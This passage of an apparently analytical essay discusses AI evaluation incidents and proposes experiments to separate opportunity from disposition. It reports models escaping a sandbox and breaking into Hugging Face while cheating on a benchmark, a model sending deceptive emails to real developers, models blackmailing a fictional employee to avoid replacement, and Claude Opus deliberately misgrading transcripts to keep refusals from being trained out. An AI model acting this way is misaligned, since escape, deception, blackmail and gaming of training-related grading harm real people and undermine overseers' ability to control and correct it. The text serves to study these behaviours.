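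In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which came to light before the others, models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment, whereas Irregular's tests gave models an open connection by mistake. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). This makes the incident closer to reward hacking. The test still supplied the flaw and the benchmark, but the models did far more to create their own opportunity. Researchers asking whether such behaviour recurs should count this incident separately from those at Irregular.

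The Record reports that Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers during a test run by a different operator, the UK's AI Security Institute. That test deliberately allowed internet access, so a model can act against real people during a test even without Irregular's mistake.

### Separating the opportunity from the disposition

A shared test can explain why models from different companies all had the chance to do the same harmful thing, and why the harm took the same form, since without the affair in the scenario they would have nothing to threaten Kyle with. But it can't explain why only some models took the opportunity. That difference has to come from the models, and so from their training.

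One useful change to the blackmail test would keep the plot but add an email explaining that the replacement is automatic and Kyle can't stop it, which would make the threat pointless. A model that uses blackmail to reach a goal should then give it up, while a model that is continuing a familiar story has less reason to. Another version could give Alex's role to a human employee who faces dismissal. If models are imitating stories about AI in particular, blackmail should be less common in that version.

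Lynch and colleagues made a similar change in a task with much less plot. They asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct grade was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this grade would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74% of the time. When the prompt said the opposite grade would have that effect, the rate fell to 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. This result fits goal pursuit better than imitation, but models from other developers gave far fewer wrong grades, and the refusals all concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

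A different operator should also write its own blackmail scenarios, without adjusting them to any of the models under test. If blackmail were rare in every company's models under the new scenarios, the original scenario would explain much of the apparent convergence. If it remained common, researchers could repeat Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment on models capable of office work. If removing stories about AI from the training data reduced blackmail in base models from several developers, that would be good evidence that the behavior was borrowed from those stories.

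An operator could study break-ins safely by building convincing copies of outside organisations inside a properly sealed environment. It could then vary whether the prompt defines which targets are allowed, and when the model finds evidence that it has gone beyond them. Anthropic thinks that clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If models from several developers still carried on after finding the evidence, the operator could next train two copies of each on security exercises. One copy would be rewarded only for finding the flag, and the other would also be rewarded for stopping at the boundary. If the first copy of each developer's model carried on more often than the second in another operator's tests, common selection would be a likely cause.
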